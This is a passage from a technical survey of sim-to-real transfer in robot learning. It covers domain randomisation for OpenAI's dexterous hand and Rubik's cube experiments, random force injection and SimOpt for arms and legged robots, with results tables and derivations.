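| Masses of the block and hand parts | 50–150% | Every episode |
| Friction | 70–130% | Every episode |
| Damping in the joints | 30–300% | Every episode |
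| Strength of the motors' response | 75–150% | Every episode |
| Gravity | Typical error of 0.4 m/s² along each axis | Every episode |
| Delay of each motor | None or 80 milliseconds, with equal probability | Every episode |
| Lasting error in the block's measured position | Typically 5 mm | Every episode |
| Changing error in the block's measured position | Typically 1 mm | Every step |
| Chance of a random force on the block | 0.1–10% per step | Every episode |

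In line with Jakobi's rule of varying noise levels between trials, random forces acted about once in 80 seconds in some episodes and more than once a second in others, so the policy couldn't rely on a particular rate. The typical size of the sensor errors never changed, so a policy could in principle have come to depend on them, as the jittering light seeker of 1995 did. In 2019 the team randomised the noise levels too.

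### Removing one kind of randomness at a time

To find out which randomisations mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies and ran each ten times on the real hand. They interleaved the trials so that any change in the hand would affect all five policies. The table shows how many targets each policy reached in a row.

| Simulator used in training | Median | Mean | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
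| All randomisation | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
| No random physics | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| No randomisation | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

The policy trained without randomisation needed about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of computing, to learn the task. With full randomisation, reaching the same level of skill took about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of computing.

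Simulating sensor noise in training made little difference here because the motion-capture system that tracked the block was very accurate. A randomly chosen trial of the fully randomised policy beat one of the policy trained without sensor noise only about 54% of the time. When ordinary cameras tracked the block instead, removing the noise from training cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

MuJoCo's model lacked the added effects, such as motor delays, slack in the tendons and moments when the tracking system lost a fingertip. The low score without them is therefore partly evidence for making the simulator more complete. It doesn't show how much randomly varying those effects contributed.

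These results are good evidence that randomisation helped the hand, although the team trained only one policy per condition. They are weaker evidence that it blocked exploits, because a policy finely tuned to one slightly wrong friction value would also fail on the real hand, and the team did not identify any specific simulator error that the weaker policies exploited.

Even the fully randomised policy managed a median of 50 rotations in a row in simulation, compared with 13 on the real hand. In some trials an edge of the block caught in one of the hand's screw holes, which were never included in the simulator. The hand also never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a ball. The team suggested that this might be because they had not randomised the parameters for rolling, or because a ball is more sensitive to details such as the screw holes.

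### Widening the ranges automatically

When Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 policy on the hand again in 2019, its median fell from 13 to 2, presumably because they had since modified the hand. Choosing the original ranges had taken months of trial and error on the robot, and the team did not want to repeat this after every change.

Their alternative, automatic domain randomisation, starts from a single simulator and widens each range as the policy improves:

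1. Set every parameter to its measured value, so that each range has zero width.
2. In some training episodes, choose one parameter and one end of its range. Fix the parameter there, draw all the others from their ranges, and record how well the policy does.
3. When that end of the range has enough results, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.
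4. In the remaining episodes, draw every parameter from its current range and train as usual.

Suppose friction currently ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 times its normal value and the step is 0.02. If the policy does well when friction is fixed at 1.1, the upper end moves to 1.12. If it does badly at 0.9, the lower end moves to 0.92.

The team measured the overall width of the ranges by

$$\mathcal H=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

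where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the two ends of each range. Doubling every range raises $\mathcal H$ by 0.69.

Jakobi's first networks could not cope with a crude, highly varied simulation, and starting with narrow randomisation ranges helps with this problem. In a simulated comparison, a policy whose ranges grew during training learned faster than policies trained from scratch with fixed ranges, and of those, the ones with the widest ranges learned slowest.

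But the algorithm uses no data from the real robot. A range stops growing where the policy begins to fail, which may be well short of the parameter's real value or far beyond it. If the policy succeeds at the edge of a range by exploiting an error in the simulator, the range still widens. The algorithm also sets only one parameter to its limit at a time, so it rarely tests the policy on several extremes at once.

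The table shows results for the block, with 500 trials per policy in simulation and ten on the robot hand. The team tested all the policies in the same simulators, with ranges it had set manually.

| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of 2018, rerun in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
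| Automatic ranges, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The two policies trained for 14 days had the same network and computing power. The one with manually set ranges did slightly better in simulation but far worse on the real hand. By the team's measure, the automatic ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide.

However, the team had chosen the hand-set ranges for the robot as it was in 2018 and did not retune them. The comparison therefore shows that automatic ranges can replace retuning, but not that they beat well-tuned ranges. The best policy also had much more training than the others, so its score does not come from wider ranges alone.

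### How often the hand solved a Rubik's cube

Akkaya and colleagues then trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn. The policy had to carry out each step, which was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top.

In the tests, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as difficult as solving it but easier to set up. Every trial used the same sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation in every trial, and sensors inside the cube measured its face angles in all but the last condition. Each percentage comes from ten trials.

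| Policy | Face angles from | Median steps | Half the sequence (22 steps) | Whole sequence (43 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors | 12.5 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | Sensors | 22 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as above | Cameras | 10.5 | 20% | 0% |

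Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 6% to 51%. The long sequence makes the hand look less reliable than it was at each step. If every step were equally hard, a 20% chance of completing all 43 would mean each step succeeded about 96% of the time. At 99% per step, the hand would complete the sequence about 65% of the time.

OpenAI announced that the robot's success rate was 60%, falling to 20% for a scramble of maximum difficulty. The 60% was for half the test sequence, and the scramble was an ordinary one, drawn at random with the official competition software. Akkaya and colleagues point out that no cube needs more than 26 quarter turns and that only about three positions need that many. The test scramble therefore almost certainly had a shorter solution, and the success rate for a typical cube is probably between 20% and 60%.

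Most of the public argument was about the word "solve". Design News reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI research, called the announcement misleading, chiefly because the hand had not learned which moves to make. Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* noted that both the announcement and the paper said an existing solver chose the moves. The Next Web defended the work, arguing that handling the cube is much harder than calculating the solution. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said that turning the cube's faces is much harder than turning a whole block.

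*Cube Controversy* reports that critics also objected to the sensors inside the cube. This objection matters more for judging transfer, because the hand never completed the sequence using cameras alone. But the cameras account for that failure, since the same policy did much better with the sensors.

The project's timetable gives some idea of how much work the reality gap caused. Irpan (2019) points out that OpenAI solved the cube with a simulated hand in two months, but needed another year to turn a block with the real hand and 14 more months to solve the cube with it.

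### What a policy with memory can infer

A policy needs memory to infer values that stay fixed for an episode, such as block size, friction and motor delays. OpenAI used a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from each step to the next.

On the real hand, the 2018 policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets, compared with 3 and 3.5 for two policies without memory. In a simulator without randomisation, networks with and without memory learned equally fast and equally well, so memory seems to help mainly when the physics varies. The size of the difference on the real hand is uncertain, because the team tested these policies at different times and the 2019 rerun showed that changes to the hand can greatly alter a policy's score.

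Researchers can also look for the inferred values inside the network. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that they could use the network's internal state after five seconds to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80% accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, predictions from the internal state were close to chance at first but improved quickly. Accuracy exceeded 80% for the cube's size but reached only 50–60% for its mass, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces.

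Policies trained with wider randomisation ranges stored more information about the block's size. The accuracy of predicting the size from their internal state rose from 68% for the narrowest ranges to 83% for the widest, though the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

This doesn't prove that the policy used the information, because a larger block pushes the fingers further apart and any record of their positions would reveal the block's size. To test whether it did, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the team erased the policy's internal state, the next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again.

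In other trials, the team resampled the physics and left the memory intact. The policy slowed down again and was more likely to fail than after losing its memory, presumably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. It recovered over the next few flips. This is the best evidence of adaptation, because neither the cube's position nor the memory changed at the switch.

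The team calculated the average times only from trials that reached 50 flips. If it had included shorter trials, those with the hardest physics draws would have dropped out of the average early, and the average would have improved even for a policy that did not adapt.

These tests took place in simulation, and the evidence from the real hand is less direct. The hand often dropped the block or cube soon after the start, as one would expect if the policy had not yet inferred how the hand moved. The 2019 policy also kept turning the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a plush giraffe, but they did not count successes in these trials.

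### Why only the value network may see the true values

Reinforcement learning often trains a value network alongside the policy. This network predicts how much reward is still to come, and training makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than predicted. OpenAI gave its value network exact positions and joint speeds, but gave the policy only noisy measurements of the fingertips and the object. Akkaya and colleagues say they did not explicitly supply the randomly drawn simulator parameters, but a designer may safely give them to the value network.

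Giving the value network the true physics parameters can make its predictions more accurate. Suppose a good policy reaches 10 targets when the block is slippery and 40 when it is not. Without friction as an input, the network predicts the average, 25, so an episode that reaches 12 targets with a slippery block falls below the prediction, and training discourages the actions that led to it. With friction as an input, the network predicts 10, so training encourages those actions.

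This information does not leak into the policy's inputs or change what training aims for. Let $h$ be everything the policy has observed, $a$ its action and $b$ the value network's prediction. In the basic form of the method, subtracting the prediction from the reward changes the average update to the policy by

$$-\,b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=-\,b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)=0$$

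because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to one. The result holds even if $b$ depends on the friction, as long as it doesn't depend on the action just chosen. OpenAI's training method also used predictions in place of some later rewards, so a poor value network could still mislead it. But nobody needs the value network on the robot, and after training the team can discard it.

The policy has to run on the robot, where nobody can supply the true friction. Even a careful measurement might not help, because a friction coefficient in MuJoCo's soft contact model may not correspond exactly to the friction of real rubber. A policy trained with the exact coefficient would probably come to rely on it. If the policy could also see the random forces before they acted, it could prepare for each one.

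### A bound on the reality gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for giving controllers memory in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. A simple example shows why memory matters. A robot on a circular track gains a point for every centimetre it moves clockwise and loses one for every centimetre it moves anticlockwise. It senses only its position, and in half of all episodes its motor runs backwards.

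Without memory, any rule that moves the robot clockwise with a normal motor moves it anticlockwise with a reversed one. A robot with memory can try one step, detect which way it moved, and then choose the right command. Over 1,000 steps of a centimetre each, it loses at most two points compared with a robot given the motor's direction at the start.

The general result concerns a family of $M$ simulators, one of which the program draws with equal probability for each episode of $H$ steps. The gap is the best possible score on the real system minus the score of the trained policy. The proof assumes that the real system is one of the $M$ simulators and that training finds the best policy with memory for the whole family. It also assumes that from any state, some policy can reach any other state within an average of $D$ steps. Then

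$$\text{gap}\le O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

The gap grows roughly with the square root of the episode's length $H$, so the average loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. If every pair of simulators also differs clearly in at least one situation, the policy can tell them apart quickly, and the gap grows only with a power of $\log H$. In the general case, no policy can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{DMH}$.

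For one step of the proof, suppose some policy falls at most $C$ points short of the best score in every simulator. The trained policy has the highest average score across the family, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. Shortfalls are never negative, so its shortfall in any one of the $M$ simulators is at most $MC$. The real system is one of these simulators, so the gap is at most $MC$. The rest of the proof constructs the supposed policy, which explores to learn which simulator it is in.

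The bound is of little use for short tasks. With 100 simulators, a $D$ of 10 steps and the hidden constant set to one, it is smaller than the episode length only for episodes longer than about 2.6 billion steps, which would take the hand more than six years at 12.5 commands per second.

OpenAI's hand also violates the assumption that any state can be reached from any other, because it can't pick up a block it has dropped. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to $H$. The hand illustrates why, since a policy that has to experiment to learn the friction may drop the block while still learning.

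For continuous ranges, such as OpenAI's friction values, the proof requires the policy to score similarly in the real system and in simulators close to it. The bound is then inversely proportional to the probability of drawing one of these close simulators. Doubling the widths of ten ranges cuts that probability, and so weakens the bound, about a thousandfold, yet OpenAI's policies transferred better with wider ranges. The two results are compatible because the bound describes the worst case. It also assumes that the ranges include the real system's values, which is more likely when the ranges are wider.

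### When inference picks up an artefact

Inferring a hidden value, such as a block's weight from how much it resists the fingers, is useful if the value is similar on the real robot and can be inferred in a similar way. But a policy with memory can also learn patterns that occur only in the simulator, and these may lead to mistakes on the robot.

The 2018 simulator contained at least two such patterns. Each simulated tracking failure hid the fingertip for exactly one second. Each random force faded at a fixed rate, losing half its strength in about five and a half seconds. A policy with memory could learn to wait out the second, or to brace against a force as if it would continue. On a real robot, a tracking failure may last longer and a knock may end at once. Andrychowicz and colleagues do not report either behaviour in their policy, but their tests were not designed to detect it.

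A designer could pick a new random duration for each failure and a new random fade rate for each force, while keeping the block's mass and friction fixed throughout the episode. The policy could then still infer the physical values but would gain little from timing the artefacts. To check a finished policy, the designer could change only the duration of the simulated failures and see whether performance drops more than the missing data would explain.

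Memory could also help a policy recognise individual draws, as in the earlier example where ten pushes were enough to identify one of 100 recordings. Akkaya and colleagues thought a sufficiently varied simulator would prevent this, because the network could not store a separate solution for every draw and would have to learn a general way of adapting. Their experiments fit this explanation but did not measure how many draws the network could have memorised.

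### Dexterous hands since the Rubik's cube

Later work on robot hands has kept much of OpenAI's approach. *DeXtreme* (2022) also trained a recurrent policy to turn a cube, and did so entirely in a randomised simulator, Isaac Gym, which runs on graphics processors. Its reward penalised large commands, fast joint movements and sudden changes in the joints' targets. Penalties like these can discourage systematic exploits that randomisation would miss, such as the simulated fish's rapid tail flutter.

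Researchers were still worried about flaws in their simulators in December 2025, when *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* appeared. The paper cites both of OpenAI's hand experiments and DeXtreme.

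## Legged robots trained with random pushes, random physics or a corrected simulator

A walking robot depends on contact as much as a robot hand does, and one bad step can make it fall. Researchers who train walking robots randomise much the same things as OpenAI did for its robot hand. They have also tested applying random forces instead of randomising parameters, and correcting the simulator with recordings from the real robot.

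### What a training run randomises

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. They simulated 4,096 robots at once, in episodes of up to 20 seconds, with a new command every 8 milliseconds. A training run amounts to about three months of simulated walking.

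The table lists what the program varied for the policies that represented standard domain randomisation in their experiments.

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Ground friction | 60–140% of normal |
| Masses of the body parts | 60–140% |
| Centres of mass of the body parts | Up to 3 cm either way |
| Inertia of the motors' moving parts | 60–140% |
| Extra damping in the joints | 0–2.9 newton-metres per radian per second |
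| Motor strength | 80–120% |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0–10 milliseconds |
| Sensor readings | Random noise and bias |
| Speed given to the body by a push | 0–0.5 m/s |

The range for joint damping is wide partly because TOCABI's motors turn the joints through 100:1 gears, which make the torque at the joint hard to predict.

Many teams also vary the ground. *Robust High-speed Running for Quadruped Robots via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) scattered 100 boxes, each up to 4 cm high and one metre wide, at random angles at the start of each episode. Other teams start with nearly flat ground and make it rougher as the policy improves.

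### How hard a push is

Simulators usually describe a push as a change of speed, which is easy to convert into a force. Changing the speed of a robot of mass $m$ by $\Delta v$ takes an impulse of

$$F\,\Delta t=m\,\Delta v$$

The Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, weighs 12 kg according to *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025). Changing its speed by 1 m/s therefore takes 12 newton-seconds, for example a sideways push of 120 newtons (about the robot's own weight) for a tenth of a second. Pushing TOCABI from a standstill to 0.5 m/s takes 50 newton-seconds, or 500 newtons (about half its weight) for a tenth of a second.

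To stay upright after a push, the robot usually has to step in the direction it is falling. The pole from the first section shows how far. If the robot's centre of mass is at a height $h$ above the supporting foot, its distance $x$ from that foot roughly follows $\ddot x=(g/h)\,x$. A robot moving at speed $v$ comes to rest above its foot only if it places the foot ahead of its centre of mass by

$$x=v\sqrt{h/g}$$

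At a height of 30 cm, a push of 1 m/s requires a step of about 17 cm, and a push of half that size requires half the step. As with the pole, pushes of random strength and direction force the policy to use its sensors, in this case to tell how fast the body is moving.

Pushes can still come at predictable times. *Seeing-Eye Quadruped Navigation with Force Responsive Locomotion Control* (2023) describes a robot meant to guide people, which received a strong push every 3 seconds. Each push lasted between 0.24 and 0.48 seconds and set the body's horizontal velocity to a random value of up to 0.75 m/s along each axis. A policy with a long memory could learn the interval and widen its stance just before each push. This policy probably could not, because its network had no recurrent memory and even its force estimator received only the last 25 time steps.

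A designer can remove the pattern by giving every time step the same small chance of a push. At 50 commands a second, a chance of 1 in 150 produces a push every 3 seconds on average, and the time since the last push doesn't help predict the next.

Pushes that change the velocity instantly are also unrealistic. Changing the A1's speed by 1 m/s within a single 5-millisecond step would take a force of 2,400 newtons, about twenty times the robot's weight. The unrealistic force probably does little harm if the policy mainly learns to recover from the push. But a policy that learned to recognise a push by the sudden jump in velocity might react late to a person leaning on the robot.

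### Random forces instead of random parameters

Choosing ranges for dozens of parameters takes a lot of work. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) argued in *Crossing the Gap* that published successes with domain randomisation understate this effort, and they tested a simpler method called random force injection. It keeps the physical parameters fixed and adds a new random force to each joint or moving object at every time step. The forces average zero, so the designer only has to choose how large they can be.

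The comparison used a real Sawyer robot arm, with policies trained in MuJoCo. The arm had to move its tip to within 1 cm of a target, push a block to within 3 cm of a target, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a goal. Domain randomisation required ranges for 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, and took several days to tune. Random forces required 7 to 13 ranges and took a few hours to tune.

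The table shows results on the real arm for policies without memory. Each percentage comes from 21 trials for reaching and pushing and 7 for sliding.

| Randomness in training | Reached target | Pushed block to target | Slid object to goal | Object fell off plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
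| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Policies trained with random forces succeeded 18 times at reaching, compared with 13 for random parameters, a difference that could be chance. The difference for pushing, 17 compared with 7, is unlikely to be. However, the policy trained with random parameters succeeded in only 55% of its pushing trials in simulation, compared with 100% for the one trained with random forces. The parameter ranges had apparently made the task too hard to learn, so the result reflects tuning as much as transfer. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than the alternatives when tuning time was limited.

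Policies with memory generally did worse. With random parameters, a policy with memory reached the target in 14% of trials, compared with 62% for one without. OpenAI had found the opposite with its robot hand. Short episodes may explain the poor results, as Valassakis and colleagues also suggest. Their episodes lasted 6 to 8 seconds at ten commands a second, which left the policy little time to infer the physics and then use it.

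### Random forces on walking robots

Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, first released in 2022, adapted random forces to four-legged robots, which can fall over, unlike a bolted-down robot arm. Random forces above 5 newtons, applied at every step to the body of a simulated ANYmal C, made it learn to hop on all four legs at once. This gait resisted disturbances well but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot, so they applied random torques only to the joints.

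They also added a second kind of torque that stays constant for a whole episode. With both kinds at once, the torque on a joint is

$$\tau=K_p(q^*-q)-K_d\,\dot q+\tau_r+\tau_o$$

The first two terms are the ordinary motor controller, which pulls the joint angle $q$ towards the target $q^*$ that the policy chooses and resists fast movement. The program redraws $\tau_r$ at every control step and $\tau_o$ once per episode.

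The constant torque can have nearly the same effect on a standing robot as an extra load, even though the simulated robot's weight doesn't change. Suppose a robot carries an extra 10 kg, its four legs share the weight equally, and each foot is 20 cm in front of or behind its knee. Each knee then needs about 4.9 newton-metres of extra torque to hold the load, so a constant error of 4.9 newton-metres at each knee has nearly the same effect.

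Torques that change at every step cannot do this, because they average out. If they range up to 20 newton-metres in either direction, a single torque is typically about 12 newton-metres, but the average of 100 is typically only about 1.2. These torques act more like small random variations in how quickly a joint reaches its target, which resemble variations in delay or friction.

Campanaro and colleagues compared several ways of using the two torques. They trained the policies in Isaac Gym and tested them in another simulator, RaiSim, where ANYmal C had to climb stairs not used in training. A trial counted as a failure if the robot fell or moved less than 2.5 metres in 8 seconds. The researchers changed one condition at a time and ran 50 trials at each setting. For example, they varied the body's mass from 22 to 65 kg, although the policies trained with random torques had been trained only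 at 27 kg.

When the body's mass varied, the success rate was on average 53% higher with constant torques than with torques redrawn at every step. The paper's preferred method, which gave half the simulated robots constant torques and the other half changing ones, did about as well as constant torques alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from errors that last a whole episode. This agrees with Jakobi's reasoning about the wheels of his maze robot, whose errors also lasted a whole trial.

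The two best methods often performed nearly as well as standard practice, and sometimes better. Standard practice combined extensive domain randomisation with a neural network trained to imitate ANYmal's motors. The test favoured standard practice because RaiSim also simulated the motors with such a network, while the policies trained with random torques were trained without one.

The team then ran policies trained with the half-and-half method on a real ANYmal C and a real A1. They tested the ANYmal C indoors and outdoors, and with an unmodelled robot arm on its back. They kicked the A1 and walked it over wet ground. These runs show that the method can transfer, but the team reported no success rates or comparisons with the other methods on the same robots.

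### What a random force can imitate

A force can stand in for so many errors because every error in the simulated physics eventually changes how something accelerates. Suppose the simulator treats a joint as having inertia $m$ and responding at once to the motor torque $u$. The real joint has extra inertia $\Delta m$, damping $c$ and a delay $\delta$:

$$(m+\Delta m)\,\ddot q(t)=u(t-\delta)-c\,\dot q(t)$$

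Moving everything except $m\ddot q$ to the right-hand side gives

$$m\,\ddot q(t)=u(t)+d(t),\qquad d(t)=\big[u(t-\delta)-u(t)\big]-c\,\dot q(t)-\Delta m\,\ddot q(t)$$

Adding the torque $d(t)$ at each moment would therefore make the simulator exactly right. Cha and colleagues derive the same result for a whole robot, including errors in gravity and contact. A large enough range of random torques will include the right value at any single moment.

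Over a whole movement, however, random torques almost never follow the right pattern, because damping opposes the motion at every step. If a leg swing lasts 40 steps and each random torque is equally likely to help or oppose the motion, all 40 oppose it in only about one in a trillion swings. A torque that stays constant for an episode doesn't reproduce damping either, because it opposes the leg's motion as it swings forward and helps it as it swings back.

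Delay is also hard to imitate with random forces, because the missing torque depends on what the policy has just commanded. *HiLo* (2025) therefore added a separate random delay when training a humanoid to imitate human movements under the two kinds of random torque. Random forces do not add sensor errors, so they cannot prepare a policy for a misaligned camera or a drifting estimate of speed. They also do not stop a policy from exploiting a simulator error that is present in every draw, such as the spring's energy gain.

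### Forces that depend on the robot's state

Cha and colleagues used a small neural network with random weights to produce forces with a pattern. At each step, the network receives the robot's state and outputs a torque of up to 50 newton-metres for each joint, plus a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. They redraw the weights at the start of every episode and never train them. In one episode the torques may act like damping in the left knee, and in another like a spring in the hip. During training, the value network receives the true forces, but the policy doesn't.

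Only half of the simulated robots received these forces, because the policies needed undisturbed practice to learn a proper gait. The team compared the method with the standard randomisation in the table above and with a version of Campanaro's random torques. They trained all three kinds of policy in Isaac Gym. The table shows the policies' average forward speed in MuJoCo when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s.

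| Test in MuJoCo | Random parameters | Random torques | State-dependent forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Most damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Added springs in the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

None of the policies had trained with springs. The springs pulled each joint back towards its starting angle with a torque of 250 newton-metres per radian, so a joint 0.2 radians (11 degrees) away was pulled back with 50 newton-metres, the largest torque the random network could produce. The policies trained with state-dependent forces still moved, but at less than half the requested speed.

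The policies trained with random parameters were slow even with normal joints, so they may not show this method at its best. In Isaac Gym, with parameters drawn from the ranges they had trained on, they completed 94% of 20-second walks, compared with 82% for policies trained with random torques and 99.7% for those trained with state-dependent forces.

On the real TOCABI, policies from all three methods walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor and followed speed commands about equally well. But on a gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with random parameters fell, while some of those trained with random torques and all of those trained with state-dependent forces crossed it. This is better evidence than the simulated tests because the mat's softness was real, but it comes from only a few policies per method and one kind of soft ground.

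### A robot that needed no randomisation

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) questioned whether walking robots need random physics. They trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed parameters. The real robot walked, trotted and paced using these policies without further training, although earlier researchers could not transfer similar gaits directly to the same model of robot.

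The team then made the conditions harder until the robot fell. The real robot could trot with an extra 10 kg on its back and pace with 8 kg. It tolerated an added delay of 16 milliseconds, whereas its actual delay was less than 4. The manufacturer's figure for body mass was usually accurate to within 5%, so the policies could tolerate far larger errors than the simulator probably contained.

Xie and colleagues traced the earlier failures to policies that received no estimate of the body's velocity and to motor controllers that were much stiffer. Stiffness is the gain $K_p$ in the controller formula above. If a foot lands early and stops a joint 0.1 radians short of its target, the motor applies a torque of 4 newton-metres with a gain of 40 newton-metres per radian, and 16 newton-metres with a gain of 160. With a low gain, the policy in effect controls force instead of position, so small errors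 in the timing of contact matter less.

When the team restored either of these choices, the policies failed on the real robot, even after training with random masses, inertias, motor gains and delays. The table shows the largest delay and the strongest steady sideways push that each kind of policy withstood in simulation.

| Gait and design | Random physics in training | Largest delay | Strongest push | Transferred to the robot |
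|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, standard design | No | 17 ms | 43 N | Yes |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | No | 12 ms | 22 N | No |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | Yes | 38 ms | 13 N | No |
| Trot, standard design | No | 17 ms | 50 N | Yes |
| Trot, stiff motors | No | 17 ms | 18 N | No |
| Trot, stiff motors | Yes | 41 ms | 12 N | No |

Randomisation more than doubled the delay the policies could tolerate but made them easier to push over. The training delays went up to 20 milliseconds, about five times the robot's actual delay, so most of the added tolerance was unnecessary. Xie and colleagues conclude that randomisation can be "neither necessary nor sufficient", and recommend randomising only parameters that tests have shown to matter.

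### Why wide ranges make a robot cautious

Xie and colleagues also trained the standard trotting design with random physics. Its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the real robot.

The training objective explains why. Suppose a policy earns reward in proportion to the distance it covers and has to use the same gait in every simulator. A fast gait covers 1.1 metres a second but falls almost immediately in some of the simulators, while a slow gait covers 0.9 metres a second in all of them. The slow gait earns more on average if the fast one falls in more than 18% of the simulators. If the real robot resembles a simulator in which the fast gait stays upright, the trained policy is slower than it needed to be.

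Randomisation ranges can also be too wide for a policy to learn the task. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated arm to open the drawer of a cabinet whose position varied. The arm succeeded when the position had a standard deviation of 2 cm, but at 10 cm it learned only to reach the handle. In another task, the arm had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole, and wide ranges produced pegs too big for the hole and ropes too short to reach it.

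### What a defender of randomisation can answer

The Laikago experiments do not show that random physics is useless for all walking robots, because trotting at about 1 m/s is a fairly gentle task. *Robust High-speed Running for Quadruped Robots via Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a fast-running robot always fell within 20 seconds in a second simulator if any part of the randomisation was left out of training. Xie and colleagues also expected a larger reality gap for running and jumping. They acknowledge that some robots have motors or delays that need extra modelling or randomisation, and TOCABI, with its high-ratio gears, may be one of them.

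Their policies also had no memory, so each had to find one gait that worked in all the simulators. A policy with memory could start carefully, infer from the first few steps how the robot responds, and then speed up. OpenAI's hand policies seemed to do this when they flipped the cube faster after the first flip. Xie and colleagues accept that such policies need randomness in training, but they would randomise the surroundings rather than the robot.

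The Laikago training also included some randomness. As in most reinforcement learning, the program added a random error to each action so that the policy would explore. The error had a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians, which at a gain of 40 changes the motor torque by about 3.3 newton-metres. This is close to random force injection, and the policy had to recover from small mistakes in every episode. But the added errors can't by themselves explain why the policy worked on the robot, because the stiff controllers turned the same errors into torques four times as large and still failed there.

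The comparison in the table is also limited, because both designs it tested with randomisation were already failing. For the standard design, Xie and colleagues report the loss of speed, but also that randomising only the delay let the policy tolerate 32 milliseconds of delay instead of 17, in simulation and on the robot. This supports choosing carefully which parameters to randomise more than it supports avoiding randomisation.

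### Fitting the ranges to real trials

Instead of guessing the ranges, a designer can let the real robot narrow them. The method of Chebotar and colleagues, called SimOpt, alternates between training in simulation and brief trials on the robot:

1. Train a policy on simulators drawn from the current distribution of parameters.
2. Run the policy on the real robot a few times and record what happens.
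3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulators with different parameters and measure how far each run differs from the recordings.
4. Shift the distribution towards the parameters that gave the closest match, then start again.

If $p_\phi$ is the current distribution, the new one, $p_{\phi'}$, solves

$$\min_{\phi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_{\phi'}}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\phi'}\,\|\,p_{\phi}\big)\le\varepsilon$$

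Here $D$ measures the difference between the simulated run $\tau_\xi$ and the real one. The condition on the right limits how far the distribution may move in one update. Without it, the program might jump to parameters for which the current policy behaves quite differently, and the comparison with the recordings would be of little use.

SimOpt keeps a distribution over simulator parameters instead of a single best value for each, because different values can produce similar motion. Chebotar and colleagues found that the joints' compliance, or give, and their damping were correlated, since extra damping can make up for too much compliance. A few recordings are not enough to determine each value separately, so the policy has to work for the combinations that remain plausible.

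The team tested SimOpt on robot arms, not on walking robots. With the initial distribution, which amounts to ordinary domain randomisation, a real arm missed the hole with its swinging peg. After two rounds with three real trials each, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Another arm could at first only start to open a real drawer, because it pressed too hard on the handle with one finger. After one round, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

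In simulation, the researchers moved the cabinet 15 or 22 cm from its position during training. SimOpt found the new position and opened the drawer after three rounds for the 15 cm shift and five for the 22 cm shift. Ordinary randomisation would have needed the same wide range that the arm had failed to learn with.

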